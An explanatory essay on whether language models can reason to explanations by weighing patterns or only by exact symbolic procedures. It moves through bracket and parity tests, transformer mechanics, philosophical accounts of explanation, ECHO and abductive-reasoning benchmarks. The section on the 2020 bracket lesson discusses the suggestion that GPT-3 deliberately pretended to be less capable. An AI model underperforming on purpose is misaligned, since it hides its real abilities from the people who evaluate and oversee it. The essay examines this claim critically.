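# Whether language models can reason to explanations by pattern instead of symbolic procedure

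## What is the difference between judging by pattern and following a procedure?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and generates text by repeating the prediction. Such models have long been better at some problems than others, in ways that don't match human ideas of what is hard. They often do well where a person would weigh many rough cues at once, such as judging which explanation fits a set of facts, but have done worse where every symbol matters, such as checking whether the brackets in a string match. People disagree about what this unevenness implies about the models' reasoning. An early version of the argument concerned a fictional schoolboy.

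### The bracket lesson of July 2020

In July 2020 Arthur Breitman used AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, to play out a scene in which a teacher explains balanced brackets to a pupil called John. A string is balanced when every opening bracket has its own closing bracket later on, in the right order, so "(())" is balanced and "(()" is not. GPT-3 wrote John's answers, and one reader of the transcript counted 18 right out of 32. Random guessing would score at least that well about three times in ten. Near the end, John got a string wrong even though the teacher had already told him the answer to it.

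Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, suggested on Twitter that this could be the first case of an AI pretending to be stupider than it is. He offered OpenAI 1,000 dollars if it could tell definitively whether GPT-3 had "deliberately" held back in that run, and he expected nobody to collect. Showing that GPT-3 also failed on comparable strings under many other prompts would not win the money, though he granted that it would answer the question in a less interesting way. Bird Concept (2020) reposted the offer on the forum LessWrong as *$1000 bounty for OpenAI ...*, and readers there argued over what had happened.

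The simplest interpretation was that GPT-3 could not do the task. One commenter tried to test this with a scene in which the player typed expressions into a simulated Python interpreter instead of quizzing a child. The most accurate continuation of a story about a working interpreter would reject unbalanced input, so a model that had the skill should show it there. The simulated interpreter accepted "a = a + b)" and returned 2.0000000009989. When asked for the rules of balancing, it produced nonsense about decimal places and the diameter of a circle. This is decent evidence that GPT-3 was not play-acting, but results from AI Dungeon were noisy. According to a note in another LessWrong thread, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, the first reply in the game's custom mode came from the older and weaker GPT-2.

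Other readers blamed the prompt. Users taught GPT-3 a task by writing instructions and examples into its input, as the pseudonymous writer Gwern described in notes on the model, so GPT-3 might fail with one prompt and succeed with another. A commenter on Bird Concept's post tried a different prompt, and GPT-3 correctly judged four short strings on the first attempt. Two were balanced, "( ) ( )" and "( )", and two were not, "( ) (" and ") (". This is weak evidence that GPT-3 followed a procedure, because rejecting strings that have odd length or begin with a closing bracket gives the right answer for all four without matching any pairs.

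Another possible cause was the way language models process text. They read and write it as tokens, which are often a word, part of a word or a run of symbols. Several brackets in a row can form a single token, in which case the model does not receive them separately. But Breitman seems to have put spaces between his brackets to avoid this, so tokens cannot be the full explanation.

Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-3 had imitated a poor pupil, since the model continues text and a story about a struggling child may well continue with wrong answers. Breitman leaned toward the same view, though he rejected the word "pretend". He wrote that the raw model will probably answer a factual question correctly, but in a role play it will predict that your young nephew does not know. The best evidence for this came from a different conversation, which a commenter posted in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*.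 GPT-3, writing the part of Stephen Hawking, answered that three plates with one cookie each make eight cookies. It then wrote the questioner's next line, which corrected Hawking and gave the answer as three. So a character's wrong answer does not prove that the model could not produce the right one, though nobody had seen GPT-3 make a similar correction with long strings of brackets.

One commenter proposed a cleaner test, which was to write one prompt with a clever speaker and one with a dull speaker, and compare the probability that GPT-3 gives to the correct answer in each. A large gap would suggest that GPT-3 had failed because it was imitating a dull speaker, and no gap would suggest that it couldn't do the task. The test is sensible, but it doesn't explain why GPT-3 struggled with brackets when it could produce passable dialogue and some working code.

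### Weighing an explanation

Explanatory reasoning, which philosophers also call abduction, means forming or choosing a hypothesis that would account for what someone has observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) separates an older sense of the word, which concerns how people come up with hypotheses, from the modern one, which concerns how explanation justifies belief in them. The modern sense is also called "inference to the best explanation", and its textbook rule is to infer, from a set of candidate explanations, the one that best explains the evidence. The conclusion goes beyond the evidence, so it can be false even when every observation is correct.

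The University of Washington's *Wet Grass* gives a version of a standard example. Holmes leaves for work, notices that his grass is wet, and wonders whether it rained or he left the sprinkler on. Then he sees that his neighbour Watson's lawn is wet too. Rain would account for both lawns, so it becomes more likely. Since rain already explains Holmes's own lawn, he has less reason to suspect the sprinkler.

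Some invented numbers show how a verdict like this behaves. Suppose that rain and the sprinkler start out equally likely, and that each further cue multiplies the odds by how much better rain predicts it than the sprinkler does (this assumes that the cues are independent once the cause is fixed):

odds after = odds before × ratio for cue 1 × ratio for cue 2 × ratio for cue 3

Say a wet lawn next door favours rain 5 to 1, a wet street 8 to 1 and a grey sky 2 to 1.

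| What Holmes sees | Odds of rain against sprinkler |
| --- | --- |
| Neighbour's lawn wet, street wet, sky grey | 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 to 1 |
| The same, but he does not look at the sky | 5 × 8 = 40 to 1 |
| The same, but the sky is clear (1 to 2) | 5 × 8 ÷ 2 = 20 to 1 |
| Neighbour's lawn wet, sky grey, but the street is dry (1 to 20) | 5 × 2 ÷ 20 = 1 to 2 |

The verdict is a matter of degree, and it mostly stands when one cue goes missing or even points the other way. It also tolerates sloppy weighing. If Holmes underrates the wet street by half, rain still leads by 40 to 1 in the first row. (Philosophers dispute whether inference to the best explanation should agree with this kind of probability calculus. The tolerance for rough weights does not depend on how that comes out.)

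The last row shows a limit to this robustness. A dry street beside wet grass points to a sprinkler, as The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation* notes of the same example. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim and Harry had a row that ended their friendship, but someone has just seen them jogging together, so presumably they have made up. That inference may no longer hold if we learn that they are former business partners with money matters still to settle. A single fact can therefore overturn the best explanation, but most facts about a scene carry too little weight to do so. *On inferring explanations and inference to the best explanation* gives an example at the opposite extreme, in which a houseplant lies in pieces with pawprints around it, and a whimpering dog cowers with soil on its nose and paws. We would still blame the dog if either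 the whimpering or the pawprints were missing.

A pattern judgement, then, is a graded verdict that comes from weighing many cues together and that usually survives small changes in the input.

### Counting brackets

A symbolic procedure is a fixed sequence of exact operations on symbols, in which one wrong step can make the result wrong. For brackets of a single kind the usual procedure keeps a running balance, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets so far:

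1. Start at 0 and read the string from left to right.
2. Add 1 for an opening bracket and subtract 1 for a closing one.
3. Reject the string if the balance ever falls below 0, or if it does not end at 0. Otherwise accept it.

Here is the procedure at work on "(()())", and on the same string with its third symbol turned around.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
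| Original string | ( | ( | ) | ( | ) | ) | |
| Running balance | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | balanced |
| Changed string | ( | ( | ( | ( | ) | ) | |
| Running balance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | not balanced |

Reversing any one bracket, not just the third, changes the final balance by 2, so it always makes a balanced string unbalanced. Every bracket therefore matters, unlike the grey sky, which Holmes could ignore. The balance must also never fall below 0. The string "())(()" has three brackets of each kind and ends at 0, but it is unbalanced because its balance drops to −1 at the third symbol, where a closing bracket has nothing to close.

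Computer scientists call the set of balanced strings a Dyck language, after the mathematician Walther von Dyck. With several kinds of bracket, a single count is no longer enough. The string "([)]" has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets of each kind, but the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open. To catch this, the reader has to remember which kinds are open and in what order.

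Rough cues work well on short strings, which complicates any test of the skill. A judge might accept any string that begins with an opening bracket, ends with a closing one and has equal numbers of both. Of the 64 possible strings of six brackets, this judge gets only "())(()" wrong. At ten brackets, 70 strings have all three features and 28 of those are unbalanced, so the judge is wrong about 40% of the strings it accepts. An examiner who draws strings at random would rarely see these errors, because most random strings lack at least one of the features. To tell the judge from someone following the procedure, the examiner has to pick strings for which the cues and the running balance give different answers.

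Parity is an even purer case. The task is to say whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. The procedure starts at "even", switches between "even" and "odd" at every 1, and has to remember only which of the two it is on. On 1101 it goes odd, even, even, odd. Changing any single digit flips the answer, so someone who can see every digit but one, and has no hint about the hidden one, can do no better than guess at random, whereas hiding one cue made almost no difference with the dog and the houseplant.

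A LessWrong thread, *How well can the GPT architecture solve the parity task*, reports a test of GPT-3 on this task with spaces between the digits. The model mostly copied the previous line. It generally gave 0 and 1 probabilities of about 50:50, as expected from a model that keeps no count. The question's wording and its examples disagree about which digit stands for "even", but a model that followed either convention would have favoured one digit. This result bears on the argument about John because the parity prompt contained no pupil to imitate. It makes inability the likelier explanation for the bracket lesson too, but doesn't prove it for that transcript.

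The trouble also continued after GPT-3. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, judged an unbalanced string of eleven brackets to be balanced.

### How a language model produces an answer

GPT-3 and most language models since are transformers. A transformer is a fixed stack of layers that processes all the input tokens in parallel. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector, and every layer updates all of these vectors. The operation that lets one position use information from another is attention, which takes a weighted average. At position i, the layer computes weights a₁ to aᵢ, one for each token up to that point. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The result is

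a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aᵢvᵢ

where each v is a vector that the layer derives from the token at that position. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately, and the next layer repeats the process with weights of its own.

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. It produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks a token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so each token gets 96 layers of processing, whether the question concerns six brackets or six hundred. The running-balance procedure instead needs one step per bracket, and each step depends on the one before.

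A transformer takes weighted averages over many tokens, much as Holmes weighs his cues, but this doesn't by itself limit it to judging by pattern. The weights depend on the input, the network between the averages is not linear, and dozens of layers can compute things that one average cannot. However, the number of layers is fixed, while the textbook procedure takes more steps for longer strings. A different method that fits within the layers may still reach the same answer.

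The mismatch applies most directly when a model answers without any written working. A model can also write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that it can read back before it answers. For brackets, it might write the balance after each symbol: 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. Each forward pass then only has to find the last number and the next bracket and add or subtract 1, because the text stores the running balance. GPT-3 users had found this technique by the time of the parity thread. The commenter who reported the 50:50 result suggested writing out the steps for each example, and called it "somewhat cheating".

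Developers have since trained language models to write a long chain of thought before they answer, usually through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outcomes). These are called reasoning models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* linked them to better performance in mathematics, coding and science, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. The report also found that performance was still uneven in early 2026. General-purpose models could excel in complex settings but fail at simple tasks such as counting objects, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

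### What is in dispute

Pattern judgement alone may be enough for some good explanations. Rough weights on familiar cues were enough to explain the wet lawn. Other explanations depend on exact calculation. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, and John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed an undiscovered planet as the cause. Astronomers found the planet, Neptune, soon afterwards, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the case as a model of inference to the best explanation. Astronomers could notice the discrepancy only because the predicted orbit had been calculated precisely. How much a pattern judge can explain may depend on how often explanations need such calculation, and on whether the judge has to think of the hypothesis or only pick it from a list.

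The other question is whether failure at exact tracking counts against a model's reasoning in general. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that GPT-2 had no idea what it was talking about, partly because it could not follow a simple sequence of events. A contributor to *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* ran the same examples on GPT-3, which handled them well, and concluded that it had some reasoning ability, though less than an adult human. Another reader, commenting on physics interviews with GPT-3 in the same thread, suspected that some of the answers paraphrased material the model had memorised from the web. Bracket and parity tasks appeal to people on both sides because the number of possible strings doubles with each added symbol, so the answers can't all be memorised. The tasks are a clean test of whether a model can carry out a procedure, but it is much less clear that they test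 what Holmes did when he looked at Watson's lawn.

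## Can explaining be a matter of recognising patterns?

Whether a system that judges by recognising patterns can explain anything depends partly on what an explanation is. An influential account from the 1940s made explaining look more like following a formal procedure, such as checking that brackets match, than like guessing a cause, such as why the grass is wet.

### Explanation as derivation

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, began with a thermometer. Someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury drops for a moment before it shoots up. Their explanation is an argument from particular conditions and general laws:

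| Part of the argument | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Conditions | The thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury, and it is in hot water. |
| Laws | Glass and mercury both expand when heated, mercury considerably more. Glass conducts heat poorly. |
| Conclusion | The mercury first drops, then rises. |

The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside, so the mercury sinks. Once the heat reaches the mercury, it expands more than the glass did and climbs.

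Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include general laws, and the derivation must actually need them. The premises must be testable by observation or experiment, at least in principle. They must also be true, so a well-supported explanation that later turns out to be false was never correct.

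If someone writes the premises in a precise enough language, checking that the conclusion follows is a symbolic procedure. Removing one premise can break the deduction, just as removing one bracket can break a formula. Without the law that mercury expands more than glass, the premises don't guarantee that the column in a thermometer ends up higher than it began. The discovery of Neptune fits this account well, since the strange path of Uranus follows from Newton's laws once the premises include another planet.

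Everyday explanations fit less well. We say a car overturned because a tyre blew out at speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone. Hempel and Oppenheim treated such cases as incomplete. Sometimes the missing premises are too obvious to mention, as when we say a lump of sugar disappeared because someone put it in hot tea. In other cases nobody could supply them. A critic who traces an artist's style to a neurosis may have found a clue, but has not given enough information to predict the style.

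Hempel and Oppenheim also considered a rival view from the nineteenth-century logician W. S. Jevons, who held that we can sometimes explain a thing just by noticing what it resembles or what it is, for instance that shooting stars are pieces of a comet. They answered that this explains the light in the sky only if we already assume laws about how friction produces heat and light. More generally, they held that recognising a pattern explains something only if we also assume relevant laws.

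In *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, Hempel (1962) kept the deductive pattern, which he illustrated with a loosened jar lid, but also allowed explanations whose laws are statistical and make an event only probable. This relaxes the demand for strict deduction but does not address a separate problem involving a flagpole.

### The flagpole

Suppose a flagpole is 9 metres tall and the sun stands about 37 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow on level ground must be about 12 metres long:

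shadow = height ÷ tan 37° ≈ 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12

This is a good explanation of the shadow. But the same law and the same angle also let us go the other way:

height = shadow × tan 37° ≈ 12 × 0.75 = 9

The second derivation meets all four conditions. Its premises are true and testable, it needs a law, and the conclusion follows. Yet the pole is 9 metres tall because somebody made it that way, not because of its shadow. Philosophers usually credit this kind of counterexample to Sylvain Bromberger, and the common diagnosis is that explanation has a direction, roughly from causes to effects, which derivation lacks.

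The flagpole case is awkward for Hempel and Oppenheim because they held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether we already know the event happened. Calculating a pole's height from its shadow predicts what a tape measure would read, but it doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. So a machine could carry out every derivation flawlessly and still be unable to distinguish the ones that explain. Exact symbol handling is not sufficient for explanation, though the case doesn't show whether it is necessary.

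The four conditions also have a practical limitation, because they let someone check a finished explanation but not come up with one. Holmes, for example, has to think of the sprinkler before he can derive anything from it.

### Churchland's prototypes

Paul Churchland, a philosopher of mind, asked what goes on in someone who understands an explanation. Churchland (1989) drew on the artificial neural networks of the time, including one that Gorman and Sejnowski had trained to tell mines from rocks by sonar.

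The inputs to that network were the strengths of an echo in different frequency bands. They passed to a layer of "hidden" units, each of which added up its inputs, multiplied by the weights on their connections, and became more or less active as a result. The hidden units in turn drove the output units, which classified the echo as a mine or a rock. Nobody wrote a rule for what a mine sounds like, because training set the weights by comparing the network's output with the right answer for many recorded echoes and adjusting them a little each time to shrink the error.

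An activation space has one dimension for each hidden unit, so every echo lands at one point in it. Imagine a version with only two hidden units and invented numbers. After training, typical mines land near (0.9, 0.2) and typical rocks near (0.2, 0.8). These two centres are the prototypes. A muffled echo arrives and lands at (0.7, 0.3):

distance to the mine prototype = √(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.22

distance to the rock prototype = √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71

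The echo is much closer to the mine echoes, so the network classifies it as a mine. A slightly different echo would usually be classified the same way, so this is a pattern judgement.

According to *Brainwork*, McCauley's (1993) review of Churchland's book, Churchland regarded understanding an explanation, putting a thing in a category and recognising it by sight as "essentially the same kind of computational achievement". In each case an input activates a prototype, which contains a great deal of information that was not in the input. A biologist who recognises some squiggles under a microscope as mitochondrial DNA at once understands why they play no central part in meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. This also explains why understanding often comes all at once, which would be odd if it always came at the end of a derivation.

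Inference to the best explanation is then a kind of pattern completion. A trained network can often produce the right output from a noisy or partial input, because the input is close enough to a prototype to activate the whole prototype. Churchland called this vector completion, and he explained scientific discovery similarly. In his account, when Christiaan Huygens proposed that light is a wave, he applied prototypes he already had for sound to light.

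McCauley lists the standards Churchland used to judge whether an activated prototype was a good explanation: it should be rich, the input should point to it without much ambiguity, it should be the correct one among those available, and it should belong to the most unified set of ideas possible. Churchland had some experimental support for the last standard. Networks with too many hidden units tend to learn their training examples as separate special cases and then do badly on new ones, whereas networks with fewer hidden units have to learn something general.

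One objection is that the sonar network doesn't explain anything, because it can label an echo "mine" without containing anything about why metal reflects sound as it does. Hempel and Oppenheim made the same complaint about shooting stars. Churchland could answer that the network's prototypes are tiny. He estimated that a typical prototype in a human brain carries information on at least a hundred million elements, and a prototype that rich could include how mines are made, what they do and how sound behaves when it hits them. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test because it leaves open how much a prototype must contain before activating it counts as understanding why.

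The flagpole is a problem here too. Someone who knows flagpoles can fill in the shadow from the pole or the pole from the shadow equally well, but only the first is an explanation. To distinguish explanation from mere inference, the prototype would have to represent that the pole causes the shadow. Perhaps human prototypes do represent this. But then the causal content distinguishes the explanation, and calling the process recognition doesn't account for that content.

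McCauley, a sympathetic reviewer, also argued that Churchland did not explain how a scientist comes up with the new context or notices the analogy. Huygens could apply his prototypes for sound to light only after something led him to look at light in that way. The theory therefore accounts better for how people choose among familiar kinds of explanation than for how they find an unfamiliar one.

Churchland's ideas have a new relevance because language models are neural networks. In *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Matthew Brown, a former student of Churchland's, argues that transformers differ from the networks of the 1980s in ways that matter a lot for engineering but little for the philosophy. If Churchland is right, reasoning simply is the transformation of vectors, and it is a mistake to deny that language models reason just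 because they do not follow explicit rules. The argument is valid, but it assumes his theory, so anyone who doubts that recognition amounts to explanation in people will have the same doubt about language models. Brown also grants that models get their knowledge of the world second-hand, through language, which Churchland often criticised as a poor way to represent the world.

### Thagard's ECHO

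Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence is more specific, and it comes with a program that anyone can work through by hand. In the theory, a hypothesis coheres with the evidence it explains, and hypotheses that explain something together cohere with each other (Thagard, 1997, *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*). Each of these links is weaker when an explanation needs more hypotheses, which penalises elaborate explanations. Contradictory propositions conflict, and so do hypotheses that explain the same fact separately, even when both could be true. For example, a meteorite and a falling sea level might both have helped to kill the dinosaurs, but scientists treat them as rival explanations. Observations have some credibility of their own, though a person may still reject one. Thagard has since tested ChatGPT on explanatory reasoning too.

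The program, ECHO, turns all this into a network. Each proposition is a unit with an activation between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). Propositions that cohere get a positive link, and those that conflict get a negative one. A special evidence unit, whose activation stays at 1, passes activation to the observations. Thagard's usual settings are 0.04 for positive links, −0.06 for negative links and 0.05 for decay, the share of its activation that a unit loses at each step.

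At every step each unit adds up the activations of its neighbours, multiplied by the weights of the links. Call this sum the net input. If a is the unit's current activation, the new one is

a × (1 − decay) + net × (1 − a), when the net input is positive

a × (1 − decay) + net × (a + 1), when it is zero or negative

The last factor in each line keeps the activation between −1 and 1. All the units update at the same time, and this repeats until the activations stop changing.

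The example of Holmes's lawn has two hypotheses, rain and the sprinkler, and three observations: his lawn is wet, Watson's lawn is wet and the street is wet. Rain explains all three and the sprinkler explains only the first. This gives four positive links between hypotheses and observations, plus a negative link between the hypotheses, because they compete to explain Holmes's lawn. We assume that the links from the evidence unit also have a weight of 0.04.

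Everything starts at 0 apart from the evidence unit. The first update raises each observation to 0.04 and leaves the hypotheses where they are, since none of their neighbours was active yet. At the second, rain receives 0.04 × (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.0048 and the sprinkler 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. By the third, the observations stand at 0.0764 and the rivals have begun to push on each other. The sprinkler's net input is

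0.04 × 0.0764 − 0.06 × 0.0048 ≈ 0.0028

and its new activation is 0.0016 × 0.95 + 0.0028 × 0.9984 ≈ 0.004. The rest of the run goes as follows.

| Update | Rain | Sprinkler | Holmes's lawn wet | Watson's lawn wet, street wet (each) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.141 | 0.140 |
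| 13 | 0.200 | 0.031 | 0.339 | 0.335 |
| 25 | 0.409 | −0.005 | 0.469 | 0.465 |
| Settled | 0.62 | −0.24 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The sprinkler hypothesis gains a little support at first because it explains something. Its support peaks at around the thirteenth update, when rain has become strong enough to push it down into rejection. The preference for the hypothesis that explains more comes from the links and was not explicitly programmed. If Holmes never looks at the street, rain still settles at 0.51 and the sprinkler at −0.17, so the program reaches the same verdict without that cue.

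The observation about Holmes's own lawn ends up slightly less credible than the other two, even though it is the only one with two possible explanations, because its link to the rejected sprinkler lowers its activation. An activation is therefore not a probability, and 0.62 does not mean a 62% chance of rain.

*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) gives the general idea behind the program, which is to accept and reject propositions so that the satisfied constraints have the greatest possible total weight. A positive link is satisfied when the two propositions it connects are both accepted or both rejected, and a negative link when one is accepted and the other rejected. With all the observations accepted, choosing rain alone satisfies three positive links and the negative one, for a score of 3 × 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.18. Accepting both hypotheses scores 4 × 0.04 =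 0.16, and choosing the sprinkler alone scores 0.10.

ECHO can also handle much larger cases. The largest at the time, comparing Copernicus with Ptolemy, had 143 propositions. Thagard calculated that turning it into a probabilistic network of the kind developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl would require 45,348 conditional probabilities, of which ECHO's links could directly supply only 469. It was easy to invent three ratios for the wet lawn, but nobody has tens of thousands of sensible probabilities for a scientific revolution, so a rough method that doesn't need them is attractive. Thagard also varied the settings between 0.01 and 0.1 over about a thousand runs for most of his major examples, and found that ECHO performed well as long as the positive links were weak relative to the negative ones. Psychologists also found that people's ratings of competing explanations followed several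 of his principles.

ECHO is good evidence that graded weighing without any derivation can choose sensibly between explanations. But before the program starts, a person has to think of rain and the sprinkler, decide which observations matter and type in what explains what. If you swap the two names in the input, so that the sprinkler explains all three observations and rain only the first, ECHO will accept the sprinkler at 0.62, just as it accepted rain, because it has no information about what can wet a street.

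ECHO also loses the direction of explanation after the user enters the input, because its links are symmetric. The link between pole and shadow is the same whether the user enters that the pole explains the shadow or the reverse. Thagard says that explaining is a stricter relation than implying, and his theory depends on this, but the user has to apply the stricter relation. A test of whether a language model can explain things should therefore check whether it can supply the hypotheses and links as well as weigh them.

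### Does thought need structured symbols?

An ECHO unit for "the rain wet the street" has no parts, so nothing inside it stands for rain, and its label means something only to the user. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that this lack of parts is a deep fault in connectionism, the approach that models the mind as a network of simple units.

Fodor and Pylyshyn started from the fact that people's abilities come in related groups. A native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", whereas a traveller with a phrase book might have memorised only one of them. They called this property of thought systematicity, and they expected it in animals as well. It would be strange if an animal could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to pick the one where the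 triangle is larger.

They explained this by saying that thoughts, like sentences, consist of parts that can change places. A mind that can represent John, the girl and loving, and can combine them in a particular order, can think both that John loves the girl and that the girl loves John. A network with one unit for each thought could have either thought without the other. Networks can be systematic if someone wires them that way, but they don't have to be.

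Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar argument about inference. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had suggested that a network would represent a word like "coffee" differently depending on context, so coffee in a can and coffee in a man would have similar but not identical patterns. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that similarity isn't enough, because no one had explained what would guarantee that a conclusion still follows when the relation shifts even slightly between premises.

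They wrote that it would not be very surprising if a mind could manage a short inference but not a longer one of the same form. They also thought that when people do better with pencil and paper, the improvement suggests that those people knew the rule but had run out of memory. By those standards, failing on long bracket strings would not by itself show that a system lacks the procedure.

Smolensky's reply rests on a method he described in 1987. *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* showed how to store a symbolic structure as a pattern spread over many units, so that no single unit has to stand for any part of it. The structure has roles, such as the one who loves and the one who is loved, and fillers, such as John and the girl. Each role and each filler is represented by a vector. To put a filler into a role, the network multiplies every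 number in one vector by every number in the other (a tensor product). It then adds the results to store the whole structure.

Here is a small version with invented vectors, leaving out the verb. Let John be (1, 2) and the girl (3, 1). Let the role of lover be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved be (0.8, −0.6). For "John loves the girl", the four units hold these values:

| | First role number | Second role number |
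| --- | --- | --- |
| First filler number | 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3 | 1 × 0.8 + 3 × (−0.6) = −1 |
| Second filler number | 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 | 2 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.6) = 1 |

None of the four units represents John. But to find out who does the loving, the network multiplies each row by the lover role and adds up:

3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

This gives (1, 2), which is exactly the vector for John. The same operation with the other role gives the vector for the girl. "The girl loves John" combines the same vectors into a different pattern, with 2.6 and 1.8 in the first row and 2.2 and −0.4 in the second. So a network with this design that can store either thought can also store the other.

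Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that if Smolensky's patterns have parts that behave like symbols, he has described the hardware and the mind is still a symbol system. They never denied that a network could implement a symbolic system, much as transistors do. Smolensky thought this missed something, because the parts are not separately present in the pattern and the network operates on all of it at once. The dispute is partly about what counts as a "symbol", but Smolensky seems to be right that a network of graded activations can hold structure and retrieve it without error. That weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's case, which was itself an inference to the best explanation. They had written that no other explanation of systematicity seemed to be "on offer".

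Retrieval was exact because the two role vectors are at right angles, but with two numbers per role, only two vectors can be at right angles to each other. A third role would overlap with at least one of the others, and retrieving its filler would return a blend of fillers. Larger structures need either more units or some tolerance for inexact retrieval. The roles in this example were also given in advance, as the hypotheses were in ECHO. A network that learns from examples has to learn suitable roles as well, and the tensor product does not guarantee that it will.

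## How good are language models at finding and choosing explanations?

ECHO could weigh explanations only after a person had typed them in and specified what each one explained. A language model starts from ordinary sentences, so we can test whether it works out those connections itself. The first large test of this kind appeared in 2019. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but much more at some parts of explaining than at others.

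### The ART test

*Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced ART, a collection of about 20,000 short everyday stories. The model reads the beginning and end of a story, then picks the likelier of two explanations for what happened in between. In one example, Carl goes to a shop, desperate to find flour tortillas for a recipe, and leaves frustrated. The two explanations are that the cashier was rude and that the shop had corn tortillas but no flour ones.

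People wrote the good explanations, and other people changed up to five words to turn them into bad ones. The researchers then kept the pairs that were hard for BERT to tell apart. BERT is a Google language model trained to fill in missing words. This selection cut its score from about 88% to 68.9%. People scored 91.4%, and guessing would score 50%.

Carl's story is harder than Holmes's lawn in one respect: its cues are not independent once the cause is fixed, so we can't multiply one ratio for each cue as we did for the lawn. A rude cashier annoys many shoppers, but a shortage of flour tortillas annoys hardly anyone except a person who came for them. Some invented numbers show the difference.

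| | Rude cashier | No flour tortillas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of this happening when Carl walks in | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that it frustrates an average shopper | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Chance that it frustrates Carl | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Score if we ignore what Carl wanted | 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.020 | 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 |
| Score if we take it into account | 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.020 | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 |

Someone who weighs the beginning and the end separately will blame the cashier by 20 to 1, but someone who reads them together will blame the tortillas by a little over 2 to 1.

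Bhagavatula and colleagues built a version of BERT for each approach, and both scored about 69%. However, they had used the version that reads the story as a whole to select the hard pairs, which probably put it at a disadvantage. When they selected the pairs with a different model, the whole-story version scored 72.0% and the other 65.3%. So combining the cues seems to help, though it is still a graded judgement rather than an exact procedure.

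The human score is less straightforward than it looks, because it is the majority vote of three people. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 160 ART items to 120 people, who averaged 78.8% individually. If three such people made mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 88% of the time:

0.788³ + 3 × 0.788² × 0.212 ≈ 0.88

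Some items were hard for nearly everyone, including the models. People averaged 82.5% on the items that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. Models also wrote more on the items that took people longer, even after allowing for the length of the text. Arthur takes the shared mistakes as a sign that the models were reasoning about the stories and had not memorised the answers. The mistakes may also overlap because some items have no clearly better answer. If people do no better than chance on an item, a model's "error" there is weak evidence of a flaw in the model.

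### AbductionBench

ART tests only one narrow skill. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, November 2026) tests eight language models on 27 datasets, which range from everyday stories to medicine, computer faults and logic puzzles. Some tasks ask the model to choose an explanation from a list, and others ask it to produce one. In 21 of the datasets the model gets all the evidence at once, in five it has to ask for it, and in one it gets the evidence in instalments.

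The table gives percentages for ART, where the model chooses an explanation, and for MedCaseReasoning, where it reads a patient's case and must name the diagnosis without a list to choose from. The first number in each pair is for a direct answer, and the second is for an answer after a chain of thought.

| Model | ART, choosing | Medical cases, producing a diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.0 / 93.3 | 54.4 / 60.7 |
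| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88.0 / 93.3 | 62.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.3 / 92.0 | 49.3 / 54.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 90.0 / 92.0 | 42.0 / 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.0 / 88.0 | 24.7 / 25.3 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 70.0 / 78.0 | 14.7 / 18.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 71.3 / 87.3 | 23.3 / 42.7 |
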